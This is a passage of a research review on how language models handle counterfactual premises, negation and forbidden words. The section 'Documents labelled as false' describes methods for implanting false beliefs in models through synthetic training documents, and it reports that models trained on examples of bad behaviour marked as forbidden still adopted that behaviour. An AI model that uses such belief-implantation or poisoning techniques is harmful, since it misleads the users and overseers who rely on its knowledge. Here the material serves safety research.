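A model that follows its prompt can still get a changed story wrong, because the prompt mentions only the change. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) illustrate this in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* by asking which country the Eiffel Tower would be in if Paris were in Italy. To answer "Italy", a model has to set aside its memory that Paris is in France but keep its memory that the tower is in Paris. A model that rewrites a play around one changed event also has to set aside some of what it remembers and keep the rest.

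GPT-4o and GPT-5, the latter with extended reasoning, answered yes-or-no questions about causes, for which guessing would score 50%. Each prompt included an instruction to assume that one event causes another. When the assumption agreed with the models' existing knowledge, they scored between 90% and 100%. When it added something new, they scored 60% to 75%. For example, one assumption was that heavy rain makes a boy called Timmy eat vegetables, and the question was whether the rain improves his health. When the assumption contradicted their knowledge, the models did little better than guessing.

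Some of the questions may have been unfair. One contradictory assumption is that heavy rain makes deserts expand, and the model must say whether heavy rain promotes the growth of cacti. The intended answer appears to be yes, since cacti grow in deserts. But a careful reader could accept the assumption and still answer no, because a larger desert doesn't have to contain more cacti. Such ambiguity may partly explain the scores near 50%.

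Yamin and colleagues also trained small models from scratch on an artificial network of facts, which let them control everything the models knew. Further training on counterfactual questions taught these models the shortcut of repeating whatever place or thing the assumption named. That works for Paris and the Eiffel Tower, but it fails when a model is asked where the Eiffel Tower would stand if New York were in Canada, because the assumption is irrelevant and the answer is still France. The models never became good at ignoring irrelevant assumptions. In a story, the same habit would look like over-editing.

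When the researchers included counterfactual questions from the start of training, accuracy approached 100% even on the hardest type. So these small models could learn to apply a change selectively, but they didn't learn it from brief extra training.

### Attention heads that change sides

A language model processes text through a series of layers, most of which contain several *attention heads*. Each head gathers information from earlier tokens and adds it to the model's representation of the current one. Studies by Yu and colleagues in 2023 and Jin and colleagues in 2024 identified *memory heads*, which seemed to promote the remembered answer, and *context heads*, which seemed to promote the answer in the prompt. If these roles were fixed, an engineer could make a model accept a changed ending by switching off its memory heads.

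Li, Chen and Tong (2025) found in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* that the heads' roles depend on the prompt. They switched off individual heads in Gemma 2B, a small open model, while it answered questions about capital cities. The table shows how switching off four influential heads changed the probability of the false answer in the prompt.

| Head | After one false statement | After a coherent false passage |
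|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

After a single false statement, switching off any of the four heads made the model more likely to follow the prompt. After a coherent passage, switching off either of the last two had the opposite effect. The paper calls all four context heads, although a head that suppresses the prompt's answer would normally count as a memory head.

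Li, Chen and Tong's explanation is that a head's effect depends on what it receives from earlier layers, so the same head can contribute to both memory and context. This also makes heads hard to adjust in groups. When they tried to restore the remembered answer after a coherent false passage, its probability rose from 0.03 to 0.12 with one head switched off and to 0.24 with three, but fell back to 0.14 with ten, although each of the ten had helped on its own. Their method selects heads that behave consistently across several kinds of conflict and runs the model twice, using the heads' outputs from the first run to adjust the second. Context-aware decoding avoids the problem by adjusting the final token probabilities instead of individual heads.

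Fouilhé and colleagues examined where in the layers a model begins to favor one answer over the other. They converted the model's working representation after each layer into token probabilities, as if that layer were the last. In every model family, the probabilities of the remembered answer and the prompt's answer separated clearly only in the second half of the layers. A preference could exist earlier in a form that this method can't detect.

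These measurements all cover short answers to single questions, whereas a story generator's context grows with every sentence. If heads can switch roles when the context grows from a sentence to a paragraph, an adjustment that keeps Juliet alive on the first page might later favor the original ending, in which she dies.

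## Do models act on the word "not"?

A request for a version in which Romeo and Juliet "do not die" still mentions the original ending, and the word "not" reverses it. The request works only if that word has enough influence on what the model writes.

In 2020 Allyson Ettinger, and separately Nora Kassner and Hinrich Schütze, reported that early language models of the BERT generation were largely insensitive to negation. Kassner and Schütze argued that pre-training doesn't teach negation well enough. But later studies found that some of these models did respond to negation when the prompt gave them enough context, according to *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026).

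In 2023, Truong and colleagues tested GPT-Neo, GPT-3 and InstructGPT on six sets of negation questions. According to Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, the larger models were no more sensitive to negation than the smaller ones, or were even less sensitive, and only instruction tuning eased the problem. Similarly, in the memo trap, larger models were more likely to complete a saying in the familiar way.

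### Anything but Madrid

In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested whether recent models still have this problem. They added a negation to questions from six existing datasets, so that "What is the capital of Spain?" became "What is not the capital of Spain?" Any city except Madrid is a correct answer to the second question.

Two of the datasets cover facts about the real world, two require reasoning about invented worlds, and two ask about images. The negations were "not", "n't", "never" and "by no means". After removing questions that were ungrammatical, ambiguous or changed in meaning, Yoon and colleagues had 105,048 pairs of ordinary and negated questions, and they used about half in the final evaluation. They asked a model the two questions in each pair separately. If it got the ordinary question right, they checked whether it gave the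 same answer to the negated one.

| Model | Ordinary questions correct | Same answer under negation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39% | 71% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 33% | 61% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 32% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 42% | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52% | 52% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54% | 40% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 45% | 37% |

The Llama and OLMo models can't process images, so their figures cover only four of the datasets. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, both commercial models from 2026, still repeated a previously correct answer in 52% and 40% of cases after the question had changed to exclude it. Larger models did better within the Gemma family, but size didn't help in the 2023 study.

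When the models changed their answer, 87% to 98% of the new answers were of the right kind, such as another city. So they typically failed by leaving the answer unchanged, which in a story would be reversion.

The repeated answers did not always come from parametric memory. One of the six datasets, SynthWorlds, has questions about invented people, such as who influenced the field in which Vail Thorne works, and supplies documents that contain the answer. GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its answer on 68% of these questions and Claude Sonnet 5 on 65%, each model's highest rate on any dataset. SynthWorlds is by far the smallest dataset, with 840 pairs, but the result suggests that a model can also keep giving an answer it has just found in its prompt. A tester who pastes in the original story before asking for a change may run into the same problem.

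Models repeated their original answer more often when they had assigned it a higher probability. This pattern held on average across the six open models, though its strength varied. The odds formula from the first section predicts the pattern if "not" shifts the odds by a similar factor each time.

Each model also gave certain answers to many negated questions of the same type. A model was more likely to repeat the answer that a question excluded if it was one of these frequent answers. Yoon and colleagues found this in 42 of the 44 combinations of model and dataset they could compare.

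### The trouble with an odd question

Hardly anyone would seriously ask "What is not the capital of Spain?", so a model might take it for a typing error, as with the altered riddles. Some of the other forms are even stranger, such as "What is never the capital of India?" Yoon and colleagues screened the questions with an LLM judge, which they told to assess grammar but ignore whether the questions sounded natural. They also did not compare the models with people, who might well give answers like "Madrid" to some of these questions if they read quickly.

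Yoon and colleagues also do not say whether the models could reason before they answered. They examined the open models at the point where the prompt ends and the answer begins, which suggests that those models answered immediately. A model that first wrote "the user wants a city that is not the capital" might do much better. The repetition rates are therefore best read as measuring how strongly "not" influences a quick answer to an odd question.

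The scoring seems sound. GPT-5.6 Luna judged whether two answers were the same. Some of those answers were its own, but it agreed with the majority of three human annotators in 98% of the cases they checked.

"Write a version in which Romeo and Juliet do not die" is a much more natural request. Oram's trials used a similar one, and the characters survived each time. Models asked for a story with a negated request should therefore revert to the original ending much less often than 40% to 52% of the time, but no experiment described here measured this.

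### How Madrid becomes Paris

Yoon and colleagues studied how a model gets from "Madrid" to another city by examining the internal activity of four of the open models, mainly Gemma 3 12B. They ran the ordinary and the negated question through the model, then copied parts of its internal activity from one run into the other to see which parts changed the answer. They used only questions on which the model had handled the negation correctly.

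The word "not" first affects the model's representation of the words that specify the type of answer, here "the capital of", in the early layers (around 8 to 11). In the middle layers (around 22 to 25), the effect reaches the last token of the prompt, where the model forms its answer. Very little of the effect reaches that token directly from "not".

The signal that arrives is similar for almost every question, and Yoon and colleagues call it the *negation signal*. It seems to indicate that the question contains a negation, without specifying a new answer. When they subtracted the average signal, Gemma 3 12B went back to its original answer in up to 49% of cases. The effect was much weaker in the Llama and Qwen models, so the details may differ between model families.

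The later layers then change in three ways:

1. *They suppress the original answer.* Attention heads that normally help to retrieve "Madrid" attend less to "Spain".
2. *They keep the category.* Other heads attend more to "the capital of" and raise the probability of cities in general.
3. *They promote a favourite.* Certain neurons, which process each token separately after the attention heads have gathered information, raise the probability of particular cities, such as Paris.

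None of these changes reliably ensures that the new answer differs from the one the question rules out. The neurons tend to promote the same few candidates whatever the original answer was. If Paris is one of those candidates, lowering Madrid and raising Paris works well for "What is not the capital of Spain?", but raising Paris makes the wrong answer more likely for "What is not the capital of France?"

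When the model failed, the same changes occurred but were smaller. In one important head, attention to words such as "Spain" fell from 36% to 9% when the model succeeded and from 38% to 17% when it failed. Yoon and colleagues then took 606 failures and doubled the change in 256 neurons. The model repeated its original answer in 59% of these cases instead of all of them. Removing what five suppression heads had retrieved about the original answer lowered the rate only to 95%.

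These experiments show that a stronger correction can fix some failures, but they don't fully explain why confident answers are harder to override. The researchers did not find stronger support from the heads in the failures in any of the four models, though they should have if the heads retrieved confident answers more forcefully.

### Training a stronger "not"

Yoon and colleagues used their diagnosis to design a training method, which they call Adaptive Logit Inversion Training. A *logit* is the raw score that a model gives a token before it converts the scores into probabilities. The method takes the model's own response to the negation and exaggerates it:

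target logits = original logits + β × (negated logits − original logits)

If β is 1, the target is what the model already does under negation. The method uses the smallest β of at least 1 at which some other token beats the original answer by as wide a margin as the original answer had over its closest rival on the ordinary question. The model is then trained towards that target, with a penalty for changing its answers to ordinary questions.

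The method makes the strength of the instruction depend on the strength of the prior. Suppose a model favours "Madrid" over "Paris" by 99 to 1, and adding "not" shifts the odds 33-fold towards "Paris". "Madrid" still leads by 3 to 1. The target reverses the original odds, so "Paris" must lead by 99 to 1. That requires a shift of 99 × 99, or about 9,800-fold, and a β of about 2.6. If the model had favoured "Madrid" by only 3 to 1, the same 33-fold shift would put "Paris" ahead by 11 to 1, and the method would not increase the shift further.

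Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B on one of the two factual datasets and compared their method with three standard methods. *Imitation* trains the model to give a specific alternative answer, *penalty* only makes the original answer less probable, and *preference* trains the model to rank an alternative above the original. The variety column shows the share of answers in each category that differ from the most common one.

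| Training | Answer changed, same dataset | Answer changed, other datasets | Right kind of answer, other datasets | Variety, same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 47% | 97% | 91% |
| Adaptive | 97% | 85% | 98% | 87% |
| Imitation | 97% | 87% | 99% | 8% |
| Penalty | 100% | 89% | 58% | 75% |
| Preference | 100% | 99% | 53% | 74% |

All four methods made the model change its answer far more often, but the three standard ones had side effects. After imitation training, a single answer per category made up about 92% of the responses. The penalty and preference methods often led the model to give the wrong kind of answer. Similarly, a story generator could pass a crude test by sending every doomed couple to the same safe town or by writing something that isn't an ending.

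The adaptive method did not remove the problem of favourites. When the excluded answer was the model's favourite, the method raised the share of changed answers only from 34% to 40%, while imitation training reduced it to 19%. In the remaining cases, the adaptive method reached 67%. Both of its figures are below the 85% and 97% in the table, so the paper must have averaged the results differently for this comparison. The differences between methods are therefore more informative than the percentages.

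The method improves one-line answers, where the original answer is a single word or name. In a story, thousands of different sentences could lead to Romeo's death, so it isn't obvious which token the training should make less likely.

### Shortcuts in the late layers

Zhou and colleagues reached a different diagnosis earlier in 2026. They gave six small open models 648 pairs of prompts, such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" and the same prompt without "not". For each pair, they compared the models' scores for two continuations, one correct for the prompt with "not" and one for the prompt without it.

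The models preferred the correct continuation for 92% to 97% of the ordinary prompts but only 45% to 58% of the negated ones, where guessing would score 50%. Adding the negation still shifted the scores in the right direction in 95% to 98% of the pairs, but the shift was often too small to change which continuation the model preferred. For example, a model might favour "frog" over "mammal" by 20 to 1 without the negation and by 2 to 1 with it.

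Zhou and colleagues traced many of the errors to attention heads in the middle-to-late layers. These heads promote words that usually go with "amphibian", such as "frog", whether or not the prompt contains a negation. To test this, the researchers switched off the heads from a chosen layer onwards by letting the last token of the prompt attend only to itself and to the first token, which carries no useful information. Accuracy on the negated prompts rose by 8 to 21 percentage points across all six models. Llama 3.1, for example, went from 50.5% to 67.8%.

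These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose each model's best layer using the same prompts they tested it on. Even then, the models got about a third of the negated prompts wrong, so shortcuts can't be the only cause of failure.

The shortcuts seem to form early. Zhou and colleagues tested versions of OLMo 2 saved at different points in pre-training and found that accuracy on negated prompts first fell sharply, then partly recovered and levelled off. A model apparently learns which words go together before it learns how "not" changes their meaning.

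### Two accounts of the same word

Both groups also studied how models handle negation correctly, and their findings are similar. Information about the negation moves to the phrase it modifies in the early layers, then influences the end of the prompt in the middle layers. Both found that models suppress the excluded answer and promote something in its place. They also agree that a wrong answer need not mean the model ignored "not", because the correction can be present but too weak to change the answer.

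Zhou and colleagues argue that models process negation soundly, but that a separate shortcut in later layers competes with this processing. Yoon and colleagues locate the weakness in the processing itself, which can suppress the original answer too little or promote the answer it should avoid. The first account suggests switching off the shortcut, while the second suggests strengthening the processing of negation.

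The two studies also disagree about whether construction or suppression matters more. Zhou and colleagues think models mainly construct a positive idea of what is left. When Llama 3.1 processed "not gas", its middle layers promoted "solid", and for "not located near the ocean" they promoted "inland". An LLM judge found a promoted word of this kind for more than 80% of the prompts, but a suppressed word related to the excluded idea for only about 30%. This comparison may favour construction, because far more words fit "not in Asia" than "in Asia", so a match is easier to find. Yoon and colleagues found that strengthening the neurons in Gemma worked mainly by suppression. The probability of the original answer fell steeply, and that of the alternative fell slightly.

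The choice of questions could explain part of the disagreement. "Not a gas" leaves two familiar options, liquid and solid, so a model can represent the alternative clearly, whereas "not the capital of Spain" leaves every other city in the world and the question favours none of them. Neither group tested this explanation.

Requests for new endings differ in the same way. If the explanation is right, a model can directly write an ending in which Romeo and Juliet survive, because that is the only alternative to their deaths. "Cinderella does not marry the prince" leaves many alternatives, so the result would depend more on suppressing the wedding and on what the model is most likely to write instead. This request should therefore fail more often and produce more repetitive stories. A tester could check this by comparing endings that have one natural opposite with endings that have many alternatives.

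### "Not correct" and "incorrect"

The effect of a negation can also depend on how the user words it. Hasan and colleagues gave 29 models short logic questions about words such as "probably" and "might". In one item, the premise is "Savir must be at the party", and the question is whether it is incorrect that Savir will probably be there. The right answer is no. In a matching version, they changed only "Is it incorrect that" to "Is it not correct that". They turned off extended reasoning in every model that allowed it.

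Averaged over the 29 models, accuracy was 52.3% with the prefix, as in "incorrect" or "invalid", and 33.6% with "not". Some of the strongest models showed the largest differences:

| Model | With a prefix | With "not" |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 92% | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78% | 21% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 78% | 14% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 63% | 30% |

An accuracy of 18% on yes-or-no questions is much worse than guessing, so it needs an explanation other than confusion. "Is it not correct that Savir will probably be there?" can be a request for agreement, like "Isn't it true that...?", and on that reading the right answer is yes. Hasan and colleagues acknowledge the ambiguity. If they had marked the answers according to that reading, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have scored about 82%, slightly more than it did with the prefix.

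This doesn't prove that the models understood the question as a request for agreement, because a model that ignored "not" would give the same answers. The experiment does show that a tester shouldn't build a test of negation around a phrase that people also use for emphasis. "They do not die" is a plain statement and doesn't have this second reading.

A plain statement can also be unclear because the reader has to decide how much of the sentence "not" covers. "Romeo does not die because Juliet is dead" could mean that he lives, or that he dies for some other reason. In *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026) asked two small models to identify the words that a negation covers in sentences from real reviews. The researchers marked the negating word and gave the models ten solved examples.

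The newer model, Qwen3-4B, was right 76% of the time when asked to copy out the covered words and 70% when asked to put brackets around them. Its score fell to 33% when it had to give only the last covered word, and to 0% when it had to label each token with a 1 or a 0. All four tasks require the same understanding of the sentence, so the low scores are probably due to trouble with the answer format. Even in the easiest format, though, the model got about a quarter of the sentences wrong. A user can avoid the difficulty by keeping the negated sentence short and putting any reasons in a separate one.

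### Documents labelled as false

So far the negation has been in the prompt, but training data also contains plenty of text that describes something untrue and labels it as untrue, such as a page that debunks a rumour. One might expect a model trained on such a page to learn that the rumour is false.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, found that models often don't act on the word "not". They were studying how to deliberately give a model false beliefs for safety research. They counted a model as believing a claim if it answered questions as though the claim were true, used it in related tasks and defended it when challenged. For each false claim, they generated 40,000 documents that treated it as true, such as news articles and textbook passages, and trained Llama 3.3 70B on these and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

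One variation began every document with a warning that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. In another, the warning also summarised the story and pointed out which parts were untrue. Neither warning did much to reduce belief in claims that sounded plausible, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. The warnings reduced belief only in claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

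When the researchers showed the model the documents and asked whether they were trustworthy, it easily identified the disclaimer and classified the documents as false. During training, it either did not use this ability or used it and learned the claims anyway.

Mayne and colleagues (2026) established that the effect is robust and named it *Negation Neglect*. One of their main examples, described in Penman's *Epistemic Goggles* (2026), is the claim that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. They trained models on about 10,000 invented documents about this victory, including online arguments about whether Sheeran should have spent £4 million on a training facility. Strongly worded notices at the beginning and end of each document stated that none of it had happened, but the models still came to treat the victory as real. Marking examples of bad behaviour as forbidden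 also had little effect, as a model trained on the marked examples adopted the behaviour nearly as often as one trained on the same examples without the mark.

Penman repeated the experiment with Qwen3-8B and measured how often the trained model said that the invented content was fictional. The columns are four sets of invented claims.

| Training | Sheeran | Dentist | Novelists | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
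| Documents without notices | 22% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Documents with notices | 22% | 0% | 1% | 12% |
| Penman's method, without notices | 94% | 76% | 89% | 94% |

The notices did not consistently help. On average, the model called the content fictional about 9% of the time after training on documents with notices and 15% after training on documents without them, though the figures for the dentist claims without notices varied widely between runs.

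Penman's method, Goggles, adds a small network that is used only during training. It changes how the documents update the model's weights, so that the model learns the content and its fictional status together. Penman first trains this network to imitate a version of the model that has the documents and their status in its prompt. This takes about 190 hours of computing time on high-end chips, but the finished network also works on documents it wasn't trained on.

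### Reading a denial and training on one

According to Penman, the same models handle these notices correctly when the document is in the prompt. This is probably because a model answering a question about a document can use the notice at the top directly. Training only requires the model to predict each token of the document from the ones before it, which doesn't involve judging whether the document is true.

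If a 50-word notice precedes a 1,000-word article about Sheeran's victory, the model gets 20 times as much practice at writing about the victory as at writing notices. It could learn that such articles are false, but it can predict the article just as well by learning that Sheeran won. Penman suggests, without testing the idea, that this imbalance in length may be part of the explanation. According to Penman, Mayne and colleagues found that a solution consistent with the notices exists but is unstable, and that further training eventually moves the model away from it.

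By the same reasoning, a denial inside the claim should work better than one in a separate sentence. In "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100 metres", "not" is one of the tokens the model has to predict, so a model that had learned only that he won would predict the sentence badly. This prediction is based on how training works, and the results from Slocum and colleagues and from Penman don't test it, because their warnings and notices stood outside the claims.

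Retellings of famous stories usually resemble the labelled documents. A website might introduce a scene as David Garrick's version of *Romeo and Juliet*, but once Juliet wakes and speaks to Romeo, nothing in the dialogue marks it as a departure from Shakespeare. Training a model on thousands of such scenes to make it better at changing endings might therefore also weaken its recall of the original. The risk is probably small for a play this famous, because Slocum and colleagues' warnings did work for claims that contradicted facts a model had learned well, but it would be greater for a little-known novel.

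Slocum and colleagues also found a form of training that avoided the problem. They used conversations instead of documents, and each conversation began with an instruction saying that a set of claims was false and that the model must pretend they were true. When they removed the instruction after training, the model no longer treated the claims as true. The same kind of instruction was less effective at the top of a document. They think the model learned the claims as part of a role, which left its ordinary answers unaffected, but they did not test this explanation directly.

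A request for a new ending is much more like those conversations than like a labelled document. The user says openly that the story is changing, and the model writes the new version. If the result also holds for these requests, a developer could train a model on many of them and it would still answer correctly when asked how Shakespeare's play ends.

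## Does forbidding an outcome make it more likely?

A user who types "do not let Romeo and Juliet die" mentions death in the prompt, and a text that has just mentioned death is more likely than most to mention it again. The request might therefore make the deaths more likely, much as people who try not to think of a white bear find it harder to ignore. Psychologists call the human effect *ironic rebound*, and Daniel Wegner and colleagues demonstrated it in 1987.

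Wegner's explanation was that people have to keep checking for the unwanted thought, which keeps it in mind. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) argues that something similar happens when a user tells a model not to reveal an answer, because the model may keep track of the answer to avoid it. A simpler possibility is that any word in a prompt becomes more likely to appear in the output, whether or not the user forbids it.

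A ban can fail without backfiring. It fails if the model writes the forbidden thing anyway, and backfires if it makes the model more likely to do so. For example, a ban that lowers the chance of a tragic ending from 90% to 40% fails in two stories out of five, but it doesn't backfire. To show that a ban backfires, a tester has to run the same request without it and compare the results.

### One forbidden word

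Current models usually obey a simple ban. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) gave 15 models short writing tasks with 1 to 12 rules and checked the results with a program. When the only rule was to avoid a particular word, the models obeyed it 98% of the time. Averaged across all numbers of rules, the rate was 90%.

Avoiding a letter was much harder. The models managed it only 47% of the time when it was the only rule, presumably because banning a common letter rules out a large part of the vocabulary. Nearly a fifth of the failures on this rule were refusals that contained the letter.

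Vasileva also wrote prompts with contradictory rules to see which one the models would break. When one rule required numbers and another banned digits, the models obeyed the ban 91% of the time and never met the requirement. When one rule required a word and another banned a letter in it, they included the word 73% of the time and never obeyed the ban. So phrasing a rule as a ban does not by itself make models more likely to break it.

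The 98% figure doesn't show what happens when the forbidden word is hard to avoid. An essay about renewable energy can usually do without any one word, but a retelling of *Romeo and Juliet* is very likely to include the deaths.

### When the forbidden word is the obvious answer

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, tested this harder case on one small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The 2,500 prompts cover idioms, facts, common sense, descriptive scenes and surreal sentences, and each has an obvious one-word answer, such as "beans" for "Spill the ___". Rana kept a prompt only if an LLM judge gave the intended answer without having seen it.

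The model answered each prompt with and without an added instruction, such as "Do not use the word 'beans' anywhere in your answer." Rana collected 16 answers per prompt with the ban in place, 40,000 in all, and counted how many contained the forbidden word.

The predictor is P₀, the probability that the model answers with the forbidden word when there is no ban. This is the prior for a single word. Rana calculates it by adding up the word's possible spellings, with and without capitals or a leading space:

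P₀ = sum over spellings of P(spelling) × P(the word ends there)

The second factor keeps "Parisian" from counting as "Paris". Rana then fitted a curve to the 40,000 answers:

probability of a violation = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 × P₀), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The function σ, called the sigmoid, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

| P₀ | −2.95 + 2.76 × P₀ | Predicted violations |
|---|---|---|
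| 0.1 | −2.67 | 6% |
| 0.5 | −1.57 | 17% |
| 0.95 | −0.33 | 42% |

The average observed rates were close to the curve's predictions, at 5% for words with P₀ below 0.2 and 44% for words with P₀ of at least 0.8, but individual prompts vary widely around the curve.

For the words with the strongest priors, the ban was unreliable but still helped a great deal. The model used these words 42% of the time despite the ban, and would have used them 95% of the time without it.

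These results also show a limit of the odds formula from the first section, which assumed an instruction is equally strong whatever the prior. At a P₀ of 0.5, the fitted curve implies that the ban divides the odds of the model using the word by 4.8. If it did the same at 0.95, the model would use the word 80% of the time instead of 42%. Failure does become more common as the prior rises, but less steeply than the formula predicts.

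### Weak suppression and real backfiring

Rana also recorded the model's answer when it always picks the most probable token. With the ban in place, this answer contained the forbidden word for 624 prompts, which count as failures, and avoided it for 1,876.

| Effect of the ban on the word's probability | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Raised it | 27% |
| Left it unchanged or lowered it by up to 0.1 | 33% |
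| Lowered it by more than 0.1, but not enough | 40% |

Most failures were therefore cases of weak suppression. The ban also raised the word's probability in 13% of the successes. Across failures and successes, it raised the probability in about 410 of the 2,500 prompts, or 16%, and in most of those the model still avoided the word.

The ban's effect depended heavily on the word's prior probability, P₀. For words with a P₀ of at least 0.8, the ban lowered the probability by 0.90 in successes and 0.19 in failures, or about 0.56 on average. For words with a P₀ below 0.2, Rana's figures imply that the ban raised the average probability by about 0.01. So if the ban backfired on average, it did so for words the model was already unlikely to use.

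Even this may not be a white-bear effect, because the ban can reveal the answer. If a small model doesn't know a country's currency, telling it not to use a particular word is a strong hint. Rana didn't test this explanation.

### The last few layers

Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. Rana estimated the forbidden word's probability after each layer and found that it stays near zero until about layer 22. Without the ban, the probability then rises in almost the same way for prompts that will succeed and prompts that will fail. With the ban, it keeps rising in failures but peaks around layer 25 in successes and then falls.

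In these layers, the feed-forward networks, which process each token separately, raise the word's score, while the attention heads on balance lower it. For words with a high P₀, the networks in the last layer added 12.4 to the score in failures and 9.7 in successes, while attention subtracted 0.8 in failures and 1.2 in successes. Most of the difference between failures and successes in that layer therefore comes from the networks.

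The model attended more to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of failures, but also in 93% of successes, so this can't be what causes failure. The first version of the paper didn't include a check of the successes.

Rana then copied the model's internal state from the run without the ban into the run with it, one layer at a time. When the ban had worked, this raised the word's probability by at most 0.07 up to layer 25, but by 0.24 at layer 26. Much of the suppression seems to be completed just before the model answers. When the ban had failed, copying the state at layer 24 lowered the probability by 0.15, which suggests that the ban had made the word more active. However, Rana chose these prompts evenly across the range of P₀, so they overrepresent the unlikely words for which bans most often backfire.

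These results all come from one small model giving one-word answers, and the ban usually ruled out the correct answer. A model writing a story has far more ways to comply with a ban.

### Bans that go against a habit

Priors also come from writing habits. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) found that models followed coding rules more than 99% of the time when the rules matched their usual way of coding, and about nine percentage points less often when the rules went against it. Models also appeared to follow "use X" more easily than "do not use Y".

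*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested how well models keep following rules during a long conversation. The models received eight rules near the start of a conversation about a faulty website and had to write a detailed report between turns 5 and 25. The table shows how often Mistral Large 3 followed six of the rules, with 30 conversations at each length.

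| Rule | Turn 5 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Include the incident number | 100% | 100% |
| Never use the word "however" | 100% | 100% |
| Never write in the first person | 100% | 97% |
| Never use headings | 100% | 87% |
| Never use code blocks | 100% | 53% |
| Never use bullet points | 73% | 20% |

Gamage concludes that prohibitions weaken over a conversation while requirements last. But two of the five bans hardly weakened, and another model, Qwen 3.5, often left out a required phrase at the end of its replies. Habit may explain the pattern better, since technical reports often contain bullet points and code blocks but can do without "however". Once a model has written one bulleted list, that list also becomes part of the text it continues from.

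Gemma 4 31B followed all eight rules in each of these conversations, so the decline isn't inevitable. The decline also doesn't show that the bans backfired, because Gamage didn't run the same conversations without them.

### Do models have white bears?

Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, report ironic rebound in language models. They gave nine open models prompts that introduced a topic, told the model not to mention a certain word, and then continued with up to 1,024 tokens of other text. The forbidden word was more probable soon after the instruction than after the longest stretches of text. The effect was strongest when the intervening text was about the same topic.

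This comparison doesn't show that the ban backfired, because both prompts contain it. Any word tends to become less probable as its last mention gets further away, so a prompt that mentioned the word without banning it might produce the same result. The right test for backfiring includes a prompt without the ban. Mann and colleagues also define a measure that does this, but their headline result uses the first measure.

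The results also depend on which models were tested. Several of the nine, including GPT-2, are base models. GPT-OSS-20B, a much newer, instruction-tuned model from OpenAI, showed little rebound or even the opposite effect.

Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, made a more direct comparison. They asked Llama 3.1 8B to describe a scene, such as an arctic environment, and told it to include a concept, told it not to mention the concept, or left the concept out of the prompt. They then trained simple classifiers to detect the concept from the model's internal activity.

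The concept was easiest to detect when the prompt asked for it, harder when the prompt banned it, and hardest when the prompt left it out. Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B showed the same order when the ban described the concept without naming it. In a true white-bear effect, the concept would be easiest to detect when banned. The ban therefore leaves the concept active inside the model, but less active than an ordinary request does.

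Llama named the concept 48% of the time when told to include it, 10% of the time when the prompt left it out, and never when told to avoid it. The last figure may overstate how well the ban worked, because the paper mentions excluding outputs that broke the ban from its analyses. If that exclusion applied here, the figure had to be zero.

Descriptions written under a ban were still slightly closer in meaning to the forbidden concept than those written without one. When told not to mention self-harm, for example, the model often wrote about crisis management and safety planning. A model told to keep death out of *Romeo and Juliet* might likewise comply but still fill the play with tombs and farewells.

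Neither study shows that telling a modern model to avoid something generally makes it more likely to write it. Mentioning the forbidden thing does seem to have some influence on the model, and Rana's results suggest that this influence occasionally outweighs the ban.

### Playing Taboo

In the party game Taboo, a player describes a word so that others can guess it, without using the five most helpful words. Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Say It!*, had two open models play with 194 Italian cards. They compared three ways of enforcing the rules:

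- *Prompting*: the prompt lists the forbidden words and bans related forms of them.
- *Blocking*: software prevents the model from writing the words. It either blocks all matching tokens in advance or makes the model go back whenever it completes a forbidden word.
- *Changing internal representations*: the experimenters find the patterns of activity associated with the forbidden words and push the model away from them. The prompt doesn't mention the words.

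The table shows how many descriptions were valid.

| Method | Gemma 3 4B | GPT-OSS-20B, no reasoning | GPT-OSS-20B, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 34% | 25% | 25–34% |
| Prompting | 91% | 72% | 97% |
| Blocking in advance | 99% | 83% | 92% |
| Blocking while writing | 96% | 82% | 87% |
| Changed representations | 56% | not tested | not tested |

The first two rows are good evidence that forbidding words does not generally backfire. Without a ban, the models used the words in most descriptions, and listing them as forbidden in the prompt sharply reduced their use. The method that avoided naming the words did much worse than prompting, although this may only mean that the method is crude.

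Blocking wasn't perfect because the models sometimes used the word they were supposed to describe, which nobody had told them to avoid. Blocking can also remove too much. When one card forbade an Italian phrase containing the words for "for" and "the", blocking in advance removed 2,171 tokens, including many unrelated words.

People also broke the rules. When they described words spontaneously, 82% of their descriptions avoided both the forbidden words and related forms, compared with 98% when they had time to think. Reasoning gave GPT-OSS-20B a similar advantage under prompting.

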